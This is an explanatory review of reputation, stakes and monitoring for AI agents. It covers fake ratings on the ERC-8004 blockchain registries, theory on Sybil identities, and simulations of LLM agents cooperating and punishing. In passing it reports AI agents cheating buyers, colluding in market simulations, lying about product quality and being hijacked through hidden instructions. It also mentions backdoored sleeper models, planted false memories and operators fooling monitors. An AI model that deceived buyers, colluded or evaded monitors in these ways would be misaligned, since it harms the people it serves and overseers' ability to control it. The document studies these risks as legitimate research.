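| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
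| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups look like the work of one operator. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. The group submitted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine wallets wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

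The most blatant example is on Base, where an operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of the wallets then stopped making transactions. The study's main method leaves out smart contracts, so it could not link these wallets through their funder and can miss real campaigns. The study found the pattern in a separate check that traced who had operated the contract.

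### Strangers who use the same exchange

It can also flag unrelated people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance, which sends withdrawals to large numbers of customers from a few shared wallets. Two strangers who withdrew from the same exchange and later rated different agents could therefore share a first funder. Leaving out smart contracts doesn't remove these shared wallets, because they are usually ordinary addresses controlled by a private key.

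The paper and its appendices do not describe a filter for exchange wallets. Merging groups across chains could make the problem worse, because an exchange may use the same address on several chains. A platform that sends each new user a few cents for fees would create the same false link among its users.

The problem is probably greatest on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, where many users likely arrived with money from a Coinbase account.

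One of the paper's results also raises doubts. On Base, the method flags 713 of the 770 ratings that claim proof of payment (92.6%), the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that claiming a payment means nothing, because anyone can write what they like in that field. However, they also traced 669 of the cited payments to real transactions on the blockchain. Even if every unflagged rating with a payment were among those 669, the method would still have flagged about 600 ratings that cite a real payment.

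Sellers may have bought from themselves to make their reviews look genuine, or the method may be flagging real customers. The figures don't show which is true. But a method that separated customers from fakes well should flag fewer of the reviewers who cite real payments, unless most of those payments were staged.

The effect on scores also differs between chains. For agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the study compared average scores before and after. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the typical average by 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service. Buyers are most likely to hire those agents, so this fits the usual motive for fake reviews. Flagged ratings had lowered the typical average by 9.1 points on BSC and by 0.2 on Base. Bots that hand out routine scores seem a more likely explanation for these drops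 than attacks on rivals.

The flagged shares therefore measure how many reviewers have a funding link to another reviewer, which could be quite different from the share of fakes. This matters little for BSC, because 20 wallets wrote most of the ratings there, whoever owned them. On Base, the share of fake reviewers could be well below 90.6%. Removing known exchange wallets and recounting would be a fairly simple test.

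### Earlier and later counts

Studies of Ethereum alone also found few ratings, most of them from a handful of reviewers. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on 29 January. Ten wallets held just over half of them. By 9 April, 628 of the agents had received a total of 980 ratings, 645 of them from a single address. Nearly all of those 645 carried tags for trust or for whether the agent was running. Liu therefore attributes most of the early activity to automated monitors, and does not try to judge which ratings are genuine.

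*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) analyses the same dataset as Liu, so its agreement with Liu adds little. But it also reports that only 18 of the 10,000 agents had ratings from more than one reviewer. For the other 610 rated agents, the average score reflected a single reviewer's opinion.

OB-David, a researcher on an Ethereum forum, collected a separate set of Ethereum data that runs to 9 June. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that 95% of about 34,000 agents had no reviewer, the same share as in Xiong and colleagues' figures. OB-David also found that agents rarely rated each other, and that most ratings came from ordinary wallets with no agent identity.

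A reader replied that agents might be judging one another elsewhere and recording only a few of those judgments on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, blamed Ethereum's high fees and pointed out that Base had many more ratings. However, the ratings on Base carry almost no evidence of real dealings either.

The registries have kept growing. By 3 August, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 chains. Base had 418,959 of those ratings, more than three times as many as in May. The two studies' totals are not fully comparable, because the later study relies on a public index. That index lists 11,705 ratings on BSC, fewer than half the May count, although nobody can delete a rating from the blockchain. Jin and colleagues did not check who wrote the ratings or why, so the increase on Base could come from customers, monitors or spam.

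All of these studies cover ERC-8004 only. Their results say little about a marketplace that handles payments itself and accepts ratings only from buyers.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend seven changes to ERC-8004 and similar registries.

**A shared test for live agents** would let directories hide placeholders. The suggested test checks that the registration file can be retrieved and is in the right format. Most of BSC's copied trading agents would probably pass, so a better test would also contact the service.

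Giving each tag a fixed unit and range would solve much of the problem with scales. If the registry defined "reachable" as a yes-or-no tag, it could reject a score of 65. Reviewers would also have a single tag and scale for overall ratings. Nuwa, a project with its own version of the contracts, already limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

**A summary that resists extreme values** would use the median, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. It would also limit each reviewer's weight, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop a single huge rating from distorting the score, but they would do much less against someone with many wallets. If an agent has ten honest ratings, eleven false ones from eleven wallets are enough to set the median. On Base, those eleven ratings would cost about 3 cents, plus the cost of funding the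 wallets.

Requiring **evidence of a real dealing** with every rating would do more to deter fake ones. A dishonest seller could still hire itself, but that takes more effort than submitting a score alone. The rule would also exclude honest monitors and people who used a free service. As a first step, the registry could accept every rating and report those with and without evidence separately. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because a buyer could ignore unsupported opinions of an agent's work and still see monitors' reports of whether the agent was online.

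**A cost that rises with influence** could be a stake that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute. Someone would have to decide whether a rating was false, and honest reviewers might not want to risk a deposit when they gain little from leaving a rating. The alternative is to give more weight to reviewers who have paid more, but that would favour a cheat with enough money to pass $1,000 back and forth between its own wallets.

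**A default defence against Sybils** would protect buyers who don't filter reviews themselves. One suggestion is to limit the combined influence of reviewers whose wallets were funded from the same source. Unless the registry could recognise exchanges, however, a single limit would apply to thousands of an exchange's customers together. A careful cheat could also avoid the limit by funding each wallet from a different source.

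*AgentValve* (2026) proposes to limit influence through a network of trust between agents. Honest agents extend a limited capacity to others, and a cheat cannot increase the capacity they extend to a group of false agents by adding a thousand more. An unknown but honest newcomer would also have difficulty getting capacity from them.

Xiong and colleagues think scores should not be moved between chains until each chain's scores are sound and owners can prove that two entries belong to the same agent. Otherwise, a cheat could build a reputation on the chain where ratings are easiest to fake and use it on the others.

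The researchers sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments. The paper doesn't describe the comments or say whether the proposers accept any of the recommendations. ERC-8004's second version is planned to include a standard format for proof of payment. This would make the evidence easier to check, but reviewers could still leave it out unless the new version also required it.

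## Can reputation restrain an agent that can be copied, altered or replaced?

If every rating of an agent were honest and came from a real customer, the ratings could help the travel writer predict whether a seller's data will be accurate. They could also deter the seller from cheating her, because a bad rating would mean fewer orders later.

Prediction and deterrence require different things from identity. Ratings predict an agent's behavior only if it keeps behaving roughly as it did when it earned them, so a change of model can make them useless. Deterrence requires somebody who would lose money from a bad record and can't avoid the loss by taking a new name. That could be the agent's operator, even if the software changes completely.

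Shared records make cheating much easier to deter in a large market. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes traders who meet a random partner each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If traders can see one another's records, cooperation can last if they value income in the next round at least half as much as income now. If they remember only their own dealings, that minimum rises to 99.95% in a market of 1,000 traders, because a cheat will hardly ever meet the same victim again. Both results assume that traders keep their names.

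### Newcomers who pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes a game in which players can change their names at any time, for free. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player who takes a new name can pass for a newcomer.

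With permanent names, players can sustain almost full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player who broke the rules can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with them again.

Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. If 10% of players leave each round, established players in a large market need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, and the expected loss cancels the gain from cheating. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

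1 − α ÷ (2 − α),

where α is the share of players who leave each round. At 10%, the average is about 0.95, so the market keeps most of the benefit of cooperation, but honest newcomers bear much of the cost.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always distrusting newcomers. Distrusting them only after a round in which somebody cheated would work if nobody made mistakes. But in a large market somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so newcomers would still face distrust nearly all the time.

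Real markets collect dues from newcomers in various ways. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation sent their card first. The writer could likewise ask a new seller to deliver the swimming-pool table before she pays. The seller would then risk her keeping both the table and the $40.

A market could also charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee that suits everyone is hard to find. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. A poor player who expects to gain 10 from the game won't pay more than 10 to join, but the fee would have to be above 100 to deter a rich player who gains 1 each time it cheats. Among agents, a fee high enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could easily keep out a lone developer who sells $40 datasets.

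Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one identifier for each market, and players distrust anyone without one. The intermediary can certify an identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a page inside a sealed envelope by writing on the outside, with carbon paper between them. It knows that a person has an identifier but not which one. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation while players stay anonymous.

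A market for agents would have to issue these identifiers to people or firms, since an operator can make as many agents as it likes. Somebody would still have to check that each applicant is a distinct person, and a fraudster might buy identifiers from strangers. Friedman and Resnick also assume that the public history is accurate, which is a large assumption for ERC-8004, where false ratings are easy to post.

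### Telling identities apart

Fake reviews depend on one party posing as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, the members of a network can prevent this only under unrealistic conditions.

Two strangers with nobody to vouch for them can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A network could, for example, ask every member to solve a hard puzzle within a minute. But a member with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 1,000 puzzles and pose as 1,000 members. If the tests are held at different times, even a weak computer can pass one after another and collect any number of identities.

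Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop one party from gaining many identities. If ten members can admit a newcomer, anyone who controls ten identities can admit as many more as they want. An attacker can also exploit honest members who test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 such members, the attacker could present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100.

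These defences would work if all members had nearly equal resources, tested everyone at the same moment and required more vouchers than there were dishonest members. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. A network of AI agents is even less likely to meet them, because an agent's operator can rent a thousand servers for an hour.

His result doesn't apply to networks with an authority that limits identities, and he notes that such an authority may be easy to overlook. For instance, a network that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He also doesn't claim that false identities must be free. If each one costs $100, an attacker can still have many, but fake reviews may no longer be profitable.

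### Scores with a trusted starting point

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that a market that can't keep false identities out also can't make them useless with a symmetric scoring formula, unless the formula is trivial, such as one that gives everybody the same score. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, not who the members are. If two members swapped names, they would swap scores.

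An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole market with false identities and fake ratings that match the real ones. A symmetric formula must give each false identity the same score as the seller it copies, so one of them ties with the highest-scoring seller. According to Loiseau, no symmetric formula is safe even if each attacker can add only one false identity.

The impossibility result does not cover scores that start from somebody the buyer trusts. One such method, max-flow, scores each member by how much trust can flow to it from the buyer. Suppose the buyer trusts a few reviewers, and they pass on 10 units of trust to a seller. The seller can create 1,000 false identities and give them all perfect ratings, but none can score above 10, because all their trust has to pass through the seller. The seller might still climb the ranking by cutting off trust that used to flow through it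 to a rival. PathRank, which scores each member by the best single chain of trust leading to it, prevents that as well.

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out a remaining weakness in max-flow. No false identity can outscore the seller, but all 1,000 could score 10 and together attract far more business than the seller's honest work had earned. A safer system would limit the total trust flowing to the group, as the AgentValve proposal aims to do.

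ERC-8004 allows both kinds of score. A buyer can start from a list of reviewers she already trusts, or she can use a symmetric formula that averages over every reviewer. A newcomer to the market has no such list and has to get one from a scoring service or a friend.

### How much a fresh start costs

How well reputation deters fraud depends on how long a cheat needs to rebuild it. Suppose a seller earns 10 per period and has a discount factor of 0.9, so income one period later is worth 0.9 times as much to it now. If it cheats, it loses its reputation and earns nothing until it has built a new one. It loses about 41 (10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + 6.56) if rebuilding takes five periods, but only 10 if rebuilding takes one.

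The threat of a bad reputation would therefore stop a fraud worth 30 in the first case but not in the second. Anything that makes a reputation quicker to rebuild, such as cheap fake reviews or generous treatment of newcomers, reduces the size of the fraud that this threat can deter. Even a seller that could never return would lose only 100, the present value of 10 per period for ever.

This illustration assumes that a seller's income stays the same and that its gain from fraud doesn't depend on its reputation. But buyers trust a seller with larger orders as its reputation grows, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this.

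In the model, an agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine demand, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, demand is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

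Each period, the agent chooses between honest work and cheating. If it is honest, it earns a fee on its volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a much larger share of the volume once, pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

Suppose the maximum volume is $1,000 per period. With Gatta and colleagues' basic figures, an honest agent with that much business earns $60 before any spending on quality, and a cheat takes $700. Resetting costs $50, and an agent that starts again gets only $10 of business. Gatta and colleagues chose these figures to explore the model and did not estimate them from a real market.

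Their main condition shows whether a better reputation makes cheating more or less tempting. If reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, temptation rises with reputation when

θ > f ÷ (1 − β).

Here θ is the share of volume a cheat can take, f is the fee and β is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee on each dollar of volume forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6. This is less than 0.7, so the temptation to cheat rises as the agent's reputation improves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

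Whether cheating is profitable depends on the reset cost and the value of a fresh start as well as on this condition. It is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where only cheating changes a reputation. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with $300 of business per period does better to stay honest, because its future fees are worth $180, while cheating would bring in $210 minus about $45 for the fresh start. An agent with $1,000 of business per period does better to cheat, which brings in about $655, compared with $600 from honest work. The two options are worth the same at about $446 of business per period.

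If sellers are this impatient, the busiest agent with the best record may be the one with the most to gain from robbing a buyer. The usual advice to choose the best record is sound if sellers care more about the future, but buyers can't use the model to find out which kind of seller they are dealing with.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, using a grid of 300 levels and 300 maturities. Cheating was generally worthwhile in a smaller part of this grid when agents were more patient or had to put up a larger stake. The formulas for slow-changing reputation were accurate when a period's work changed the record by 0.1%, but became less accurate as this figure rose to 20%.

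Cheating was generally profitable in fewer cases when it forced the agent to start again under a new name than when the agent could keep its old one. An agent that cheats and keeps its name gets only one period of bad feedback, which barely affects a long record. For example, an agent with 1,000 good ratings could steal from a customer and still look excellent.

This suggests that a proven fraud should count for much more than one bad rating, though most averages give it the same weight as a complaint about a late delivery. This is not a reason for markets to let agents change names, because a real cheat would choose whichever option harmed it less.

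### What stakes add and what they cost

If reputation alone is too weak, a market can require a stake. In the model, the stake is a share of the volume an agent handles. The full version of the main condition says that temptation rises with reputation when

(θ − s) × (1 − β) > f − a × s,

where s is the stake and a is the cost per period of tying up a dollar. The stake lowers what a cheat can keep, on the left, but it also lowers the profit from honest work, on the right.

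The stake may not have to be very large. In the extreme case above, if tying up money costs 3% per period, a stake of about 8% of the volume makes honesty the better choice for every agent. An agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61%, so with these figures reputation provides most of the deterrence, but not all of it.

Stakes also burden agents that would never cheat. A stake of 30% would cost an honest agent 0.9% of its volume each period, which is 15% of its fee. New business is then worth less to the agent, so it has less reason to spend money on good work that would attract customers. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases the effort that always-honest agents put into quality, and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on deposits or taking them in assets with few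 other uses.

A larger stake can even make cheating more tempting for a busy agent if tying up money is expensive. In the slow-changing case, the added temptation is never enough to make an honest agent cheat if tying up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. Gatta and colleagues did not study stakes so expensive that honest work is unprofitable.

Staked deposits depend less on identity than ratings do. A deposit protects a buyer even on a seller's first job, and a seller that returns under a new name has to post a new one. Deposits also burden honest newcomers less than entry fees do, because honest sellers get their deposits back.

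However, somebody has to decide when an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention refundable bonds only in a footnote, where they observe that simple entry fees have the advantage of needing no central authority to judge misconduct. In Gatta and colleagues' model, cheats always lose their stakes and honest agents never do. Real judges make mistakes, which could cost honest sellers more than the lost interest on their deposits. For example, a seller that deposits $40 for a week at 5% annual interest loses about 4 cents. If the judge wrongly takes the stake in one honest job out of a hundred, honest sellers lose an average of 40 cents per job.

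### The argument from dissociative identity

The agent in this model is a single decision-maker with steady aims. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that agents built on language models do not fit this description, and that reputation therefore cannot govern them. It compares rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have struggled for over a century to assign responsibility in such cases.

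Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs. The rated party must have a lasting identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and be harmed by a bad reputation. Its conduct must be visible, and both it and the community must remember what it did. New identities must be hard to get, and others must learn from seeing it punished. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied. Hu and colleagues argue that four features of agents prevent them from meeting these conditions.

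An operator can change an agent's parts while keeping its name. For example, they could use a good, expensive model to earn a high reputation score and then switch to a poor, cheap one.

An agent's persona also shifts. Hu and colleagues cite Deshpande and colleagues (2023), who found that telling a model to adopt a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. A model's character can drift during ordinary conversations even when no one is trying to change it.

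Memory is detachable because most agents' models do not change as they work. An agent keeps what it learns from a job in its current conversation or in stored notes, which the operator can delete. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which somebody tells an agent that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when its context is cleared. Outsiders can also plant false memories. Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with a 98.2% success rate just by sending agents queries.

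Agents are easy to copy. An operator can replace a banned agent with an identical one in seconds, or run thousands at once. A fraudster might imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation. Because agents work fast, one could build an excellent record by completing many small jobs within hours, then cheat on a single big order.

Hu and colleagues conclude that scores for agents can do harm. Users may hand over more important work because of a high rating, and regulators may feel less pressure to impose real controls.

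The paper relies too heavily on the older theorems. One passage says that cooperation "collapses" when names are free, but Friedman and Resnick proved that most of it can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. The paper also says that no Sybil-proof scoring can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman's result doesn't cover scores calculated from a trusted starting point. Elsewhere, the paper describes both results more accurately. The rest of its argument depends on who or what the market is trying to influence.

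### Deterring the operator

A bad record can restrain the person who runs an agent even if the agent itself is unaffected. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and loses income when buyers go elsewhere. This can work even if the operator is anonymous. The owner of the swimming-pool seller would lose orders whether or not anyone knew the owner's name. Gatta and colleagues' model applies to such an owner as well as it does to a self-interested agent.

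Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's commercial services, whose operators are easy to identify. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents. A person at the end of a long chain may take the blame for something they barely understood and couldn't control. In extreme cases there is nobody to blame, such as when an abandoned agent keeps running or an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers.

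They also discuss companies, which have reputations but no bodies. They answer that a company's reputation works because shareholders can lose money, managers can go to prison and employees can lose their jobs. This seems to support the reply more than weaken it, since an agent that sells data usually has an owner who can lose money too. Agents without owners would be an exception, but they are not a reason to give up on reputation for the others.

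Reputation does not deter an operator who has nothing to lose. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software volunteer, was a social experiment, so bad reviews would not have cost its operator any income. Reputation can also fail when an outsider hijacks a well-rated agent with hidden instructions. The threat of losing customers gives an honest operator a reason to invest in security, but it does not deter the hijacker. Researchers have begun to test whether the models themselves behave better when their scores are at stake.

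### Predicting without punishing

A track record can help buyers predict how an agent will perform even if it doesn't deter bad behavior. People check a car model's reliability figures although the car can't respond to a bad review. Easy copying helps with prediction. If 1,000 agents run the same configuration, a buyer can judge one by the work of all of them, whereas two human translators with the same training may differ a great deal.

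Hu and colleagues reply that updates, drift and planted memories make an agent's past behaviour a poor guide to its future behaviour. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and found that later safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore call an agent's reputation score systematically misleading, not just imprecise.

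That goes too far as a general claim. Hubinger and colleagues created the hidden behaviour on purpose, so their experiment shows that it is possible, not how common it is among agents on the market. Hu and colleagues don't measure how well agents' past ratings predict their later work, which probably varies a lot. If an agent's configuration hasn't changed, last week's ratings for similar jobs should be of some use to a buyer, but a two-year average may mostly describe software that no longer exists. Ratings from small jobs are a poor guide to large ones, because a dishonest operator has good reason to do small jobs honestly and wait for a large order to steal.

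Human ratings are also flawed. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that about 95% of Airbnb listings had close to the top score. Such ratings can still help guests avoid the worst places, but they are little help in choosing between two good flats.

Hu and colleagues don't expect better models to solve the problem. Safer training might make personas more stable, but operators could still swap parts and make copies. Models that keep learning from experience might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so old ratings would predict it less well. This is a fair objection to relying on one score for everything, but it matters less for deterrence, because an operator can remember losing a customer even if the agent can't.

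### Restoring continuity

Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make false identities unprofitable, but object that the market would then rely on economic regulation instead of reputation, and that a deposit doesn't address an agent's changeable parts, shifting personas or detachable memory. The first objection won't matter to a buyer who only wants accurate data. The second is partly right, because a deposit can't make an altered agent competent. But it does give the operator a reason to test an update and find its faults before customers do.

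Checking an agent's configuration deals more directly with the problem that its parts can change. Hu and colleagues want to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. A buyer would then know that every rating described the agent's current configuration.

But frequently resetting an agent's ratings would weaken deterrence. An operator who plans to update an agent on Friday, and will lose its ratings then anyway, risks little by cheating on Thursday. Honest operators would suffer as well, because each improvement would turn an established seller into a newcomer that has to rebuild its reputation. Some might put off security fixes to protect their ratings.

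A market could reduce this conflict by keeping two records. The operator's record would survive updates and mainly deter misconduct, while the configuration's record would restart after a significant change and mainly help predict behaviour. A buyer could then see, for example, that a seller had treated customers fairly for three years but had been using its current model for only two days. The operator would still need an identity that is hard to replace, and somebody would have to decide which changes are significant.

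### Limits set in advance

Hu and colleagues would prefer to make reputation unnecessary by using technical limits that apply before an agent can do harm, instead of using ratings to punish it afterwards. Besides configuration checks, they propose software that constantly compares an agent's actions with its declared rules. If the agent breaks them, the system would automatically restrict it, isolate it or shut it down.

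Automatic limits have clear advantages over reputation for some risks. A payment system that refuses any transfer above $200 protects the writer whether her agent is honest, confused or hijacked, even if the agent doesn't remember being punished. Such limits can also act within seconds, while ratings usually arrive after the money has gone.

Hu and colleagues present their proposal as a change of direction, not a finished design. It isn't clear how small a configuration change should trigger a new evaluation, and operators may learn to imitate approved behaviour well enough to fool the monitors. Nobody knows how the different controls would work together. Hu and colleagues also mention that insurance might help, but insurers don't yet have the data to price it.

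They argue that monitoring agents differs from spying on people because agents have no comparable interest in privacy, and that monitors would check compliance with declared rules, not the content of users' dealings. In practice, it is hard to check compliance without seeing that content. To check whether the writer's agent followed her instructions, a monitor may have to see what she wanted to buy, where she lives and how much she was willing to pay.

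Limits also need somebody to enforce them, and nobody on an open network has that power. An operator who plans to cheat could run its agent on a machine without the monitor. Buyers would then have to refuse unmonitored agents, which again requires a reliable way to identify them.

Limits also cannot easily guarantee good work. The swimming-pool seller could have obeyed every limit and still invented the entry fees. Until checking the work itself takes little time or money, a buyer choosing between two sellers that obey the same limits will still want to know whose earlier tables were accurate.

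## Do AI agents behave better when reputation and penalties are at stake?

In simulations, AI agents usually cooperate more or cheat less when a bad record or a fine would leave them worse off. Some of the effects are very large, but they depend on which model runs the agent and who punishes it. Few of the experiments let agents escape a bad record by taking a new name, though a cheat on an open network would try that first.

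In a typical experiment, researchers describe a game or market to a language model in a prompt, let it make choices for several rounds, and then repeat the run without one feature, such as the reputation scores. A difference between the runs shows that the agents responded to that feature in the prompt, but not that the model has become more honest. In a real market, the operator could leave the score out of the prompt, and the agent would then have no reason to act on it.

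### Choosing partners by reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system called RepuNet on groups of 20 agents with fixed names. They prompted ten agents to put their own gain first and ten to be altruistic. The first of three games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who cooperate get 3 points each and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

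After each meeting, an agent with RepuNet wrote a short opinion of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It also updated a similar note about its own reputation and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could share its opinion with a third agent. In the second game, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and in the third, they chose whether to keep agreements about sharing the returns on an investment.

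The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with the model GPT-4o mini.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The first game gave similar results with two other models. Cooperation reached 95% with RepuNet on both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10% and 25% respectively without it.

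The altruists alone can't explain these results. Even if all ten always cooperated, the selfish agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time to bring the overall rate to 93%. Without RepuNet, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time, so telling an agent to be altruistic had little lasting effect.

It is less clear which part of RepuNet made agents cooperate more. The system gave agents information about their partners, but after every meeting it also made them write about how others saw them. That writing might have encouraged cooperation by itself, and Ren and colleagues did not test it separately. Gossip added little, and in the energy game about 90% of it was positive. A buyer who relied on such gossip would hear few warnings about a bad seller.

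*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises RepuNet for including altruistic agents from the start, and studies groups where every agent is self-interested. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), that study found that gossip could sustain cooperation if agents read one another's messages before deciding how to act.

### Paying to punish others

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an earlier and harsher test in which no agent met the same partner twice. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. A donor saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After the last round, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their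 strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only slightly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and did not rise with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, success depended on how much the first generation gave away. That generation gave an average of 50% to 54% of its units in the three runs where cooperation took hold, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where it failed.

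Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. On average, Claude agents became richer, Gemini agents became much poorer, and GPT-4o agents' wealth changed little. Gemini agents punished their partner in 14% of encounters, and Claude agents in only 0.06%, or a handful of times across all five runs. If punishment helped Claude agents, it must have done so mainly as a threat. The improvement could also be chance, because there were so few runs and their outcomes differed so much.

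More recent work on punishment is discouraging. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered AI agents' contributions at every model size tested, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents punished the wrong players, and some models did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them.

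*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) lets agents choose each round between a group that can reward and punish its members and one that cannot. An agent must spend a token to punish another, so each has an incentive to leave punishment to others. The paper's main conclusion is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, "become free-riders" in such games.

### Fines under published rules

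Penalties worked much better when a program imposed them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with two firms, each run by an AI agent. Both firms could make the same two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by each specializing in a different product.

The experiment compared three sets of rules. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares and applied a published list of penalties. These started with a warning, rose to 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief. Each round, the agents received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

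The penalties are meant to deter collusion by making the expected loss at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, just as a stake deters faked work.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised and how unequally the firms split each product's sales. If competition would give each firm half of a product's sales, a 90–10 split would count as at least "strong" collusion (grade 3) and a 95–5 split as "severe" (grade 4). They tested each set of rules in 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

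| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. The penalties did not work by threat alone, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction and the program issued 427 fines in total.

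These results call for caution because the program punished firms for specialisation and concentration, the same measures that determined the grade. Agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but part of the fall came from the fines. The agents under penalties also received regular feedback that the others did not. A fourth group that received the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

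Still, the contrast with the public goods game suggests that AI agents may respond to penalties much better than they administer them. In that game, agents had to pay to punish and often chose the wrong target, while here the program punished by fixed rules at no cost to the other firm.

### Sellers that can lie about quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a situation closer to the swimming-pool sale. GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Sellers chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to describe it, and buyers learned its actual quality only after paying. A seller earned $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one described honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good.

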